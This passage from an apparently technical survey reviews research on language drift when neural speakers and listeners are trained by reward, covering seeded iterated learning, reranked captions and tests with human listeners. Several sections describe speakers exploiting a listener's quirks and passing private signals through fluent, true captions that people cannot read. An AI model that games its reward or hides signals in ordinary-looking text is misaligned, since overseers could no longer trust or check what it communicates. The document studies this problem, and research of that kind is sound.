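The entropy H(q) does not depend on the speaker, so minimizing this divergence means maximizing the probability that the speaker assigns to human messages, which is ordinary supervised training on human examples. In the translation game, those examples are French sentences paired with their English translations, so the reversed version also restores the connection between the message and the thing described. Reversing the divergence would not restore that connection without the French sentences, because human messages alone would again constrain only how often the speaker uses each message.

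### Retraining on sampled messages

Lu and colleagues' seeded iterated learning has no likelihood term in the reward. A copy of the speaker first trains on the task with the listener, for 4,000 steps in the translation game. The copy then translates French sentences, taking the most probable word each time, and the original speaker learns to imitate these translations for 200 steps. The listener then adapts to the updated speaker for 300 steps, and the cycle repeats.

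The idea comes from research on how languages change as new learners pick them up from a limited number of examples. Regular patterns survive this process better than irregular ones. The short imitation phase corresponds to the limited examples, and Lu and colleagues expect it to filter out the odd usages that reward training produces.

They first tested it in a game where they could check every word. Objects have five properties with five possible values each, which makes 3,125 possible objects, and the correct language has one word for each of the 25 values. The agents learned this language from only ten objects, because with more they solved the game completely. The agents then trained for reward on 30 other objects. Before reward training, the speaker chose the right word about 65% of the time.

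With the task reward alone, the listener ended up identifying more properties correctly than the speaker named correctly, so the speaker sometimes succeeded with the wrong word. For one value, the correct word was at first the most probable, but a word for a different value of the same property gradually replaced it. A language model trained on all the correct messages would not have helped, because the 3,125 messages are equally probable and using the wrong word always produces another of them. Seeded iterated learning kept more of the words correct and did better at the task.

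Lu and colleagues added their own measure of meaning to the translation game. A separate image model uses the English message to pick the matching photograph out of 20. The results are averages over five runs.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Language-model loss | Photograph found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task | 27.11 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Task, limited length | 26.94 | 23.41 | 5.04 | 18.9% |
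| Task and human translations | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

Limiting message length hardly improved the language-model loss, but it nearly doubled the share of photographs the image model found. Seeded iterated learning produced more probable English than the speaker had written before reward training, but the image model was no better at finding the photograph. Training on human translations made the English less probable but matched the photographs slightly better. The image model is a crude measure, since it found the right photograph only about a fifth of the time even for the speaker's original English. Still, in all three comparisons the loss was a poor indicator of how well the message identified the photograph.

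Human judges showed a similar split. Twenty-two people compared pairs of English sentences. When they could see the French original, they preferred sentences from the speaker trained with seeded iterated learning to those from the speaker before reward training in 60% of comparisons. Without the French, they preferred the earlier speaker's sentences in 59%. There were few comparisons, and Lu and colleagues do not regard the ranking as conclusive.

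The method has no term that refers to what people mean by a word. If the copy wrote "punk" for every child, the original would learn "punk" from it, because a consistent replacement is just as regular as correct usage. English meanings can survive only because the speaker starts with them and each cycle changes the speaker only slightly. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycles and continued with ordinary reward training, the speaker's English began to deteriorate immediately. Some errors appeared even with the cycles running. For a caption about a woman playing "her violin", the speaker wrote "his violin", which it had not done before reward training, and it still turned rare words into fragments such as "datawall".

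In their follow-up on supervised seeded iterated learning, Lu and colleagues measured how probable human translations were under the trained speaker, given the French sentence. This conditional likelihood revealed a weakness that the speaker's fluent output had hidden. Seeded iterated learning made human translations considerably less probable than training on the task and human translations together did.

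Under the combined training, the speaker's English collapsed after about 150,000 steps, and giving more weight to the human translations only delayed this. The collapse came when the task and the human translations began to push the speaker's parameters in opposite directions. The researchers suspect a mismatch between the TED talks, which supplied the human translations, and the captions used in the game. They solved the problem by training the temporary copy on human translations as well as the task, and letting the original speaker learn only by imitation. This avoided the collapse and gave the highest English BLEU of the methods they compared. It also made human translations more probable than seeded iterated learning alone did, though less probable than the combined training did.

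## The 2020 image-reference experiments with reranked captions

In the translation game, researchers could compare the speaker's English with a human translation, but no person had to act on what the speaker said. Lazaridou and colleagues had people play the listener. For each speaker, they collected 400 human choices between two pictures and compared them with the choices of the network that had trained with that speaker. If the network does much better than people, it and the speaker are probably relying on something other than the English meaning of the words.

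### Cartoon scenes, speakers and listeners

The pictures come from Abstract Scenes, a collection of cartoons of a boy and a girl playing outdoors, described in *Bringing Semantics Into Focus Using Visual Abstraction* (Zitnick and Parikh, 2013). Online workers first made scenes by arranging clip art on a background of grass and sky. Other workers described the scenes in a sentence or two and could call the children "Mike" and "Jenny". A third group then made new scenes from the descriptions alone, ten for each of 1,002 descriptions. As a result, many scenes in the collection closely resemble each other.

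Lazaridou and colleagues used about 10,000 scenes with around six captions each. They made 1,000 easy pairs and 1,000 difficult ones from the test scenes, depending on how similar the target and the distractor were. On the difficult pairs, a person who read a randomly chosen human caption of the target picked the right picture 81% of the time. This rose to 97% when a human speaker chose the caption with both pictures in view. Each figure comes from 50 rounds. A captioner that ignores the distractor can therefore be expected to reach about 81% with human listeners even if it writes as well as people do, and one that considers the distractor could gain another 16 points.

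Most of the speakers start from a captioning network trained on the human captions, which sees only the target. They differ in how they learn from the listener's reward of 1 or −1:

- The plain captioner does not learn from reward. Its "greedy" version takes the most probable word at each step, and another version draws 20 captions and sends the most probable.
- Reward fine-tuning continues to train the captioner's own weights, with or without a KL penalty of weight 0.1. The speaker still sees only the target.
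- Multi-task training combines the reward with continued training on human captions, which has a weight of 0.1 or 1.
- The two rerankers leave the captioner frozen and learn to choose among its captions.

For comparison, one further speaker started without any English and had to invent a use for 100 symbols.

The fixed listener had learned from human captions, selected by a simple rule for sharing few words with the captions of the distractor.

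### How the two rerankers choose a caption

Both rerankers represent each of the captioner's 20 candidate captions as a vector built from its words, ignoring their order, so "the dog chases Mike" and "Mike chases the dog" get the same vector. Policy gradient adjusts the rerankers' word vectors and other weights according to whether the listener picked the right picture.

The product of experts merges the target and the distractor into a single vector and takes its dot product with each caption's vector. A softmax, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities that sum to 1, gives each caption a score q(m). The speaker then chooses among the 20 with probabilities proportional to

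q(m) × p(m|i)^λ,

where p(m|i) is the captioner's probability for the caption given the target. Lazaridou and colleagues tried a language-model weight λ of 0, which ignores that probability once the 20 captions are drawn, and of 1.

The noisy-channel reranker compares each caption's vector with each of the two pictures separately. Its softmax runs over the pictures instead of the captions, which gives p(t|m), the speaker's estimate of how likely the listener is to pick the target. The reranker multiplies this by p(m|i). The speaker learns its model of the listener from reward, whereas Andreas and Klein trained their listener model only on ordinary captions in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (2016).

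Suppose that the target shows Jenny in a hat and Mike sitting on the grass, with a tent behind them, and that the distractor is the same except that Jenny's head is bare. With invented numbers, and three captions instead of 20, the rerankers work as follows:

| Caption | p(m\|i) | q(m) | Product of experts, λ = 0 | Product of experts, λ = 1 | p(t\|m) | Noisy channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
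| Mike is sitting on the grass | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Jenny is wearing a hat | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| The tent is in the tree | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.13 |

The caption about the tree is false, but the listener in this example has learned to pick the target when it receives that caption, so the product of experts favours it at λ = 0. At λ = 1, the caption about the hat wins because the captioner has access to the target image and gives the tree caption a low probability. A text-only model might instead give the three captions probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the false caption would still win, with a product of 0.15 against 0.12 for the hat caption.

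The listener has limited influence on the noisy-channel reranker. In a game with two pictures, p(t|m) is 0.5 for a caption that fits both equally well and at most 1 for a perfect one. A perfect caption therefore outscores an uninformative one only if the captioner assigns it more than half the uninformative caption's probability. The product of experts has no such limit, because its softmax can make one caption's score thousands of times another's.

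### What a choice among 20 captions can change

Choosing among samples also limits how far a speaker can move from its captioner. Consider a speaker that always sends the highest-scoring of n captions. Let u be the share of the captioner's output that scores no higher than a given caption. For a single random caption, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n it has the density n·u^(n−1), so the KL divergence from the captioner is

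∫ n·u^(n−1) · log( n·u^(n−1) ) du = log n − (n−1)/n,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. For n = 20 this is 2.996 − 0.95 = 2.05 nats. Researchers often treat the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. The actual divergence is smaller when the model can produce the same output more than once. With only two possible captions, equally probable, it can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the speaker draws. (The bound compares the speaker with whatever distribution supplies the candidates, which is not quite the captioner's own if researchers flatten or sharpen its probabilities before sampling.)

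A limit of 2.05 nats rules out a complete exchange of two words under a reasonably good captioner. In the earlier two-word example, where the captioner gave the wrong word a probability of 0.05, a full exchange needs 3.00 nats. The reranker can still exchange the words in many cases, because a mistake that occurs in 5% of the captioner's captions appears at least once in 64% of lists of 20. For mistakes that occur in 1% and 0.1% of captions, the figures are 18% and 2%. Protection against semantic drift therefore depends on how often the captioner is wrong and how many captions it proposes. A year earlier, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman warned in the workshop paper *Structural and functional learning for learning language use* that a reranker might refer to cats as dogs, especially with a low language-model weight and many samples.

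The limit does much less to prevent private signals made of true captions. The speaker could divide the true captions into two equally probable groups, then send a caption from one group when the target is the darker of the two pictures and from the other when it is the brighter. This would tell the listener which picture is the target and take only 0.69 nats, and every caption would stay fluent and accurate.

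### Success with the joint listener and with people

The table shows the share of difficult pairs for which each listener picked the right picture. Every speaker here that learned from reward trained with a joint listener.

| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started without English | 0.98 | | 0.50 |
| Captioner, greedy | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Captioner, most probable of 20 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
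| Reward fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Multi-task, captioning weight 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Multi-task, captioning weight 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Product of experts, λ = 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Noisy channel | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Random human caption | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
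| Human caption with least word overlap | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Human captions, product of experts | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Human captions, noisy channel | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

With 400 judgements per speaker, the standard error is about 0.02 for a human score near 0.8 and about 0.03 for the difference between two such scores. The drop from 0.81 to 0.78 when the language-model weight is added to the product of experts is therefore within sampling error. These estimates assume independent judgements. They also leave out variation between training runs, because Lazaridou and colleagues report one figure per speaker. People judged the speakers in three separate sessions, with the captioner and its rerankers in one and the fine-tuned and multi-task speakers in another, so comparisons between sessions are slightly less reliable.

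Success with the joint listener poorly predicts success with people. Across the 13 speakers that all three kinds of listener judged, the joint listener's success rate has a correlation of −0.19 with the human success rate, compared with 0.84 for the fixed listener's. The most extreme case is the speaker that started without English, which succeeded almost every time in training but only at chance level with people.

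Reward fine-tuning reduced human listeners' success with the captions from 0.78 to 0.62. With the KL penalty, success fell to 0.69, so the penalty prevented less than half of the drop. The remaining gap of 9 points is about three standard errors. The joint listener gained only 2 points over the greedy captioner, which is not surprising, because a speaker that never sees the distractor cannot fit its caption to the pair.

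This penalty did discourage captions that were wrong for the picture, because its reference model was the pretrained captioner, which takes the target image as input. But at a weight of 0.1, the penalty was weak. By the condition derived earlier for when an exchanged word survives, it outweighs the 2 points of reward at stake only if the captioner assigns the human caption more than e^20 (nearly 500 million) times the probability of the other caption.

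The product of experts with λ = 1 is the clearest sign that agents can develop private meanings in fluent English. Compared with the greedy captioner, it raised the joint listener's success by 14 points but left human success unchanged. The fixed listener's success also rose by 10 points, so some of the improvement may come from ordinary meanings that 400 human judgements were too few to reveal. Alternatively, the fixed listener may respond to details that people overlook, because it processes pictures with the same type of pretrained network as the joint listener.

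Among the speakers that generated their own captions, the noisy-channel reranker did best with human listeners. It beat the greedy captioner by 8 points, or about three standard errors, a difference Lazaridou and colleagues found significant at p < 0.005. Its score of 0.86 nearly matched that of the speaker that picks the human caption of the target with the fewest words in common with the distractor's captions. Of the reward-trained speakers that started from the captioner, it was the only one that people understood at least as well as the joint listener did.

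### Fluency scores beside human success

To measure drift, Lazaridou and colleagues used one language model that was given only the message and another that was also given the target. They also counted how many of a message's words, excluding very common ones, appear in the human captions of the target.

| Speaker | log p(m) | log p(m\|i) | Word overlap | Human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner, greedy | −8.63 | −7.72 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
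| Captioner, most probable of 20 | −8.71 | −7.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Reward fine-tuning | −442.00 | −279.55 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Multi-task, captioning weight 0.1 | −18.08 | −19.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Multi-task, captioning weight 1 | −10.68 | −10.64 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | −10.18 | −8.79 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Product of experts, λ = 1 | −8.95 | −7.94 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
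| Noisy channel | −10.02 | −8.59 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The KL penalty raised log p(m) by 430 nats, from −442 to −11.75, and raised human success by 7 points. Most of that increase in log p(m) probably came from removing strings such as "it is camping camping camping", which one of the unpenalized speaker's messages repeated at length. With the penalty, the speaker described the same scene as "mike is sitting on the tent", which is good English but has the wrong preposition, according to Lazaridou and colleagues.

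For the product of experts, the language-model weight raised log p(m) from −10.18 to −8.95 but did not improve human success. The captions were already fluent because they all came from the frozen captioner. The weight mainly moved the choice back toward the captions that the captioner would have sent anyway, and human success was exactly the same as with the greedy captioner.

Raising the captioning weight in multi-task training had a similar result. The log probability of the messages rose by 7.4 nats, while human success went from 0.71 to 0.69. Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that all their language terms limited both structural and semantic drift, but word overlap with the human captions fell from 0.78 to 0.63 in this experiment, which does not fit that conclusion well.

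Among the five speakers whose captioner received no reward training, people did best with the two that sent the least probable messages. This may be because a caption that distinguishes two similar scenes often must mention something unusual. A penalty on improbable messages discourages these captions as well as ungrammatical ones.

The difference between the two log-probabilities should be more informative about reference, because by Bayes' rule it measures how much a message raises the probability of the target. It is 1.43 nats for the noisy channel, 1.39 and 1.01 for the product of experts with λ = 0 and 1, and 0.91 for the greedy captioner. Their human scores follow the same order, although the last two tie. For multi-task training with the lower weight, the difference is −1.59, so on average those messages fit the target less well than a random scene. But the measure fails badly for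 messages unlike anything in the models' training data. It is 162 nats for the unpenalized fine-tuned speaker, which only means that one model assigns its nonsense an even lower probability than the other does.

Lazaridou and colleagues also tested whether each score predicted if a person would pick the right picture from a given message. Word overlap was a significant predictor for six of the nine speakers, log p(m) for three, and log p(m|i) for none. Thus log p(m|i) was no better than log p(m) at identifying the messages that people misunderstood. One reason may be that neither score depends on the distractor.

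The rerankers' good conditional scores also result partly from how the captions are generated, as Lazaridou and colleagues acknowledge. The captions come from a model that sees the target, so even a reranker that chose at random would send captions to which a similar model assigns high probability given that picture. The scores of −8.59 and −8.79 show that reranking did not favor the captioner's worst mistakes, but they would be much the same if a few nouns had come to be used differently.

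### "Tree" for "ground"

Lazaridou and colleagues report that the product of experts occasionally shifts the meanings of words. In their one example, the reranker with λ = 0 chose "the tent is in the tree" for a camping scene, and they interpret "tree" as referring to the ground.

The frozen captioner must have generated this sentence before the reranker could choose it. Captioners make such mistakes without any reward training. For the same scene, the greedy captioner produced "mike is wearing a hat", and Lazaridou and colleagues mark "mike" as wrong. Zitnick and Parikh report that trees appear in about half of the scenes, so the captioner had many chances to learn phrases like "in the tree". It may have completed a sentence about a tent with one of them. If that happens in one caption in 100, almost one scene in five will have such a caption in its list of 20.

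The reranker may still have learned to score the mistake higher. It learns its own word vectors entirely from reward, and nothing ties its vector for "tree" to trees. If the joint listener tended to pick pictures with a lot of open ground when it received "tree", the reranker would learn to send "tree" for such pictures. That would change what "tree" refers to, though only in sentences that the captioner proposes.

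One sentence is not enough to tell a habit of this kind from a single error. Researchers could easily have checked, because every scene comes with a complete list of its clip art. For scenes without a tree, they could compare the share of captions containing "tree" among the 20 candidates with the share among the captions sent. If the share were higher among the captions sent, and the listener more often chose treeless pictures on reading "tree", the word would have acquired a new use. Lazaridou and colleagues do not report these counts, so the example shows that a false caption can get past the reranker, but it is weak evidence that "tree" had changed its meaning.

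### Human captions that only the trained listener understood

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether private meanings can develop even when every message is good English and true of the target. To ensure this, they replaced the captioner's proposals with the human captions of the target, and the product of experts chose among these. They then varied how many other parts of the agents learned from reward. In the main experiments, they had kept the rerankers' image network and the joint listener's frozen, partly to prevent additional drift.

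| Parts that learn from reward | Joint listener | People | Joint minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Reranker and the speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Reranker and both agents' image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

The gap between the joint listener and human listeners widened by 12 points, as the joint listener's score rose by 8 points and the human score fell by 4, from 0.92 to 0.88. If each human score again comes from 400 judgements, that fall is just under two standard errors, so the harm to human listeners is less certain than the joint listener's improvement. But the human score did not rise at all, which is hard to explain if the speaker was simply choosing better descriptions.

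In this test, the joint listener read "Mike has a hat", a caption true of both pictures, and chose the correct one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the sentence might have come to mean that the hat is yellow, or that the target picture is darker. They did not establish which, and a single correct choice could be luck, but the overall scores show that the joint listener got information from the captions that people did not.

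The speaker can signal through its choice of caption while "Mike" and "hat" still refer to what they did before. A change in what words refer to should also affect a human listener differently from a change in which captions the speaker chooses. If "dog" and "cat" had swapped meanings, a person choosing between a dog and a cat would reliably pick the wrong picture, and success would fall below chance. A true but uninformative caption leaves the person guessing, with a 50% chance of success. If people always succeed when a caption distinguishes the pictures and guess when it does not, the fall in success from 0.92 to 0.88 means that the share of uninformative captions grew from 16% to 24%.

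The gap between joint and human success is only a rough measure of pragmatic drift, because it also depends on how good the joint listener is. With human captions chosen for low word overlap, the joint listener scored 14 points below people. A speaker could therefore develop a fair number of private signals before the joint listener outscored people.

*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) had shown that jointly trained agents can base their signals on details that mean nothing to people. The agents started without English. Both saw two photographs, and the speaker sent one of 100 symbols to indicate the target. After training, they also succeeded with pictures of random noise, in 95% of games if both had trained on the same photographs and in 87% if they had trained on different photographs of the same things. When the researchers swapped the target and distractor in the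 noise pairs, the speaker's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time, so the symbols seem to have encoded some comparison between the two inputs. These agents had no English meanings to preserve, but the experiment makes it plausible that "Mike has a hat" was a signal based on brightness or texture.

A later experiment lets us estimate the size of the effect. In *Evaluating Pragmatic Abilities of Image Captioners on A3DS*, Tsvilodub and Franke (2023) applied the multi-task method to pictures of a single object. Each picture has exact labels for six features, such as the object's shape, its colour and the colour of the wall, so they could check whether a caption mentioned a feature that distinguished the target from the other picture. When the agents had trained on random pairs, 57.6% of captions for pairs that shared two features mentioned a distinguishing feature. A listener that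 always used such a feature and otherwise guessed would pick the right picture 78.8% of the time, but the trained listener was right 88.7% of the time. For pairs that shared three features, the expected and actual accuracies are 76.4% and 86.2%, and for pairs that shared one, they are nearly equal.

The unexplained 10 points are close to the amount by which the gap widened in the test with human captions. Private meaning may not account for all of them, since a listener can also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out, as people do. Many of the captions were also ungrammatical, and Tsvilodub and Franke leave open whether structural drift explains some of their results. But a researcher who looked only at the listener's accuracy would have thought the captions far more informative than their words are. *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning* (2023) cites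 the results of Lazaridou and colleagues as a reason to test captions on people as well as on neural listeners.

### Training against a fixed listener

A listener that cannot adapt should prevent such conventions, and Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their speakers using rewards from the fixed listener. The table compares these speakers with versions trained with a joint listener. Both versions of each speaker played the difficult pairs with the fixed listener and with people.

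| Speaker | Fixed listener, after joint training | Fixed listener, after fixed training | People, after joint training | People, after fixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Multi-task, captioning weight 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Noisy channel | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

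Human success rose for three of the four speakers, by 2 points on average. With 400 judgements per score, the standard error of that average is about 1.4 points, so there is probably a small benefit. Lazaridou and colleagues say the fixed listener helped the weaker models, but one of these, the multi-task speaker, did slightly worse with people. The noisy-channel speaker hardly changed, as we would expect if it used few private signals to begin with.

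Success with the fixed listener rose by 7 points on average, over three times as much. For speakers trained with a joint listener, the fixed listener's score was a good estimate of human success. After training with the fixed listener, the product of experts scored 7 points higher with it than with people, and the multi-task speaker scored 12 points higher. The speakers evidently learned to exploit mistakes and habits of the fixed listener that people do not share.

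*Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) found a much more severe form of this problem. A speaker learned to describe one of three pictures of coloured shapes to a frozen listener. With a vocabulary of 15 words for shapes and colours, it succeeded in 90% of new games with that listener and in 80% with another listener trained separately on the same kind of data. When the speaker could use all 51,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, it succeeded in 94% of games with the first listener but only 36% with the second, where chance is 33%. Only 1% of the tokens it then used came from the 15-word vocabulary.

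Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to overconfidence. The frozen listener had never seen most of the tokens but still answered confidently, and the speaker found strings that happened to produce the right answers. Averaging the answers of up to 30 separately trained listeners helped, because they tend to disagree about unfamiliar messages. With 30 listeners, the share of familiar tokens rose to 48%, and speakers did much better with listeners they had not trained with. Choosing from a captioner's proposals also guards against this failure, because nearly all the messages resemble the listener's training data. That may be why the rerankers lost so little with people when they trained against a fixed listener.

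Later work with larger pretrained models has also kept the listener fixed. In *Know your audience*, Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022) froze their listeners to avoid pragmatic drift. They rewarded the speaker when one listener found the target and another did not, and they trained only a small component between the speaker's frozen image network and its frozen language model. When the second listener saw the pictures in grey, the speaker switched to colour words. At first these often did not match the picture, and both listeners found the target less often. The colour words then slowly became more accurate, and the first listener's success recovered. A listener trained jointly with the speaker might have adapted to the wrong colour words instead.

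### Where the captions come from

Lazaridou and colleagues consider co-adaptation between speaker and listener the most severe problem with their approach, and note that it also occurs in games without language. The main limitation they name for the rerankers is that reward does not affect which captions the captioner proposes. They expect poor results with a general language model such as GPT-2, whose proposals depend less on the situation and may not fit it at all.

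The same limitation affects what the experiments can show about likelihood penalties. In all the speakers, the KL penalty, the language-model weight and the noisy-channel prior used a captioner that had seen the target. The experiments used a text-only model only to measure fluency. A reranker choosing among sentences from a text-only model would seldom find one that described the target. If one in 1,000 of those sentences did, a list of 20 would include one in about 2% of games. In the other 98%, the speaker and listener could succeed only by agreeing on private meanings for sentences about something else.

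## Other reranking studies and what human listeners understood

Most other researchers who choose or tune messages with a listener's score have kept the listener frozen, so it cannot adapt to the speaker. Several also tested the messages on people, so we can ask how much of the machine listener's improvement carries over to human listeners.

### Sampled captions and a listener trained on human descriptions

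In *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, Andreas and Klein used the same cartoon scenes as Lazaridou and colleagues, four years earlier. Their captioner and their listener both learned from ordinary human captions and did not change afterwards. The captioner proposes captions for the target, and the speaker sends the one with the highest

p(m|i)^λ × L(t|m)^(1−λ),

where L(t|m) is the listener's probability of picking the target. At λ = 0 only the listener's score counts, and at λ = 1 only the captioner's. Andreas and Klein included the captioner's score because they feared that a speaker that optimized an imperfect listener would find sentences that produce the right response but do not resemble human language.

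To choose λ, they had people judge ten captions for each of 100 pairs of scenes, then worked out which caption the speaker would have chosen at each value of λ. People succeeded most often at λ = 0, but the captions were less fluent. At λ = 0.02, fluency was 4.8 out of 5, the same as for the captioner alone, and people succeeded almost as often. Larger values made the captions more generic. For one pair, the speaker sent "a hamburger on the ground" at λ = 0 and "the airplane is in the sky" at λ = 0.2.

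With λ = 0.02, one nat of the listener's log-probability counts as much as 49 nats of the captioner's. A caption that raises the listener's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 wins even if its probability under the captioner is three trillion times lower. If two captions have listener probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99, an advantage of half a nat in the captioner's log-probability is enough for the first to win. The captioner's score thus matters mainly when the listener's scores are almost equal.

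On 200 test pairs that differed in up to four objects, people picked the right scene 81% of the time, compared with 64% when the captioner worked alone. On 200 pairs that differed in exactly one object, the figures were 68% and 53%. Guessing would give 50%.

Human listeners also succeeded more often when there were more captions to choose from: 66% of the time with one, 75% with ten, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000. By the best-of-n formula, 100 captions allow a divergence of up to 3.6 nats from the captioner, and 1,000 allow up to 5.9. Both exceed the 3.0 nats that completely swapping two words required in the earlier example. The extra freedom did no visible harm, probably because the listener had learned from human captions and could not learn new meanings.

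### A weight set by a second listener

Jiefu Ou, Benno Krojer and Daniel Fried used a stronger listener and a harder task in *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning*. The speaker describes one of ten similar photographs, so a listener guessing at random would pick the right one 10% of the time. The listener is CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts to score how well a text matches an image. A captioner proposes ways to continue the caption, and the method scores each partial caption with the same kind of product as Andreas and Klein's, except that λ now weights the listener's term.

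Ou and colleagues set λ automatically, choosing the value with which another image-text model, ALBEF, most often identified the right photograph. They had fine-tuned ALBEF on human captions for this task. They did the same for two older methods that have no separate listener. Emitter-suppressor favours words to which the captioner gives a high probability for the target and a low probability for the other photographs. Incremental RSA applies Bayes' rule to the captioner's own probabilities.

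Three people then judged the captions for each of 100 sets of photographs. In the table, "matched" means the researchers adjusted the weight until the captions were about as probable under GPT-2 as the CLIP method's. Higher perplexity means less probable text.

| Captions | ALBEF's success | GPT-2 perplexity | Human success | Fluency, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner alone | 54.2% | 99 | 48.7% | 4.80 |
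| CLIP listener | 77.3% | 380 | 65.7% | 4.07 |
| Emitter-suppressor | 77.5% | 4,094 | 54.0% | 3.59 |
| Emitter-suppressor, matched | 73.2% | 367 | 63.7% | 4.54 |
| Incremental RSA | 64.3% | 2,703 | 50.7% | 2.87 |
| Incremental RSA, matched | 62.9% | 447 | 53.3% | 4.23 |
| Human captions | 74.2% | 138 | 81.7% | 4.76 |

ALBEF did slightly better with emitter-suppressor captions than with human ones, while people did 28 points worse. Only one number in the method had been fitted to ALBEF, and it was too high for human listeners. Lowering it reduced ALBEF's score by 4 points and raised people's by 10. If the 300 judgements per method were independent, the 10-point gain is about 2.4 standard errors.

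Here a text-only fluency score helped people understand the messages, because the captions had become garbled and GPT-2 could detect that without access to the photographs. Among captions that were already readable, its score was a poor guide to how well people understood them. The captioner alone wrote the most probable captions, yet people did worst with them. Three methods with perplexities between 367 and 447 produced human success rates from 53% to 66%.

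### Captions that a retriever understands better than people do

A gap between machine and human listeners can also exist before any reranking or reward. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) had ClipCap, a publicly available captioner, describe single frames from videos. A CLIP retriever, which picks the image that best matches a text, then tried to find each frame among ten from the same scene. It succeeded 27.9% of the time with ClipCap's captions and only 17.4% of the time with captions that people had written for this task.

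Dessì and colleagues gave 1,044 of these problems to people, who found the right frame 54.3% of the time with human captions and 12.8% with ClipCap's, where guessing gives 10%. The retriever scored 50.0% on the same problems with ClipCap's captions, but only because the researchers had included every problem it solved and an equal number it failed. Its 27.9% on the full set is a fairer comparison with the human 12.8%, and is still about 15 points higher.

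Most of the captions are vague, such as "A picture of a kitchen with a bunch of televisions on it." The captioner also had no access to the other nine frames, so it could not have chosen its words to exclude them. To test whether the captions ruled out only the most distant frames in the scene, the researchers left the retriever just the target and two neighbouring frames. It still succeeded 48.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance.

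The captioner and the retriever both process images with CLIP, so they may respond to the same details, but Dessì and colleagues could not identify which ones. They also tested only one captioner with one retriever. A machine listener's lead over people has to grow during training before it counts as evidence that reward training changed the language.

### A captioner tuned against a frozen retriever

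A year later the same group used such a retriever to provide the reward. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) trained ClipCap by policy gradient to help a frozen CLIP model find the target among 100 images. The reward was the log-probability that CLIP gave to the target. They used no KL penalty, fluency reward or further training on human captions.

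People then looked for the target among ten similar images, using 500 captions of each kind. They succeeded 36.2% of the time with the original captioner's captions and 47.6% after reward training, a gain of more than three standard errors. With human captions they succeeded 42.8% of the time. Dessì and colleagues stress that the tuned captioner beat the human captions, but the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors. The human captions were also a weak standard, because they came from the text that web pages attach to images, and the people who wrote it were not trying to distinguish one image from similar ones.

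Reward training made the captions more plainly descriptive. The adjectives most typical of the tuned captioner were "red", "green" and "blue", while those most typical of the human captions were "new", "other" and "musical". People understood the captions better after training, but BLEU, which measures similarity to the human captions, fell from 7.3 to 3.9, so judging the language by BLEU alone would have been misleading.

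The captions stayed grammatical without any penalty, which Dessì and colleagues attribute to the fluent model they started from. The very low learning rate of 10⁻⁷ may also have helped by keeping the model near its starting point. They suspect that harder training games could teach the captioner the quirks of one retriever. When they trained with some distractors chosen to resemble the target, CLIP's success on images from a different collection fell from 83.6% to about 82%.

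Some gains with the retriever may not carry over to people. The video frames in the 2022 study came from ImageCoDe, which contains sets of ten very similar images. Reward training raised CLIP's success on ImageCoDe's validation sets from 26.8% to 36.2%. People had barely beaten chance on the video frames with ClipCap's captions, and Dessì and colleagues did not test the tuned captions for these sets on people.

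### Larger vision-language models

Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained Molmo, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, as a speaker that describes an object in a photograph so that a listener can point to it. Only the speaker saw a red box around the object. A KL penalty with β = 0.02 kept the speaker near the original Molmo, which also received the photograph and the box, so the reference model was conditioned on the target.

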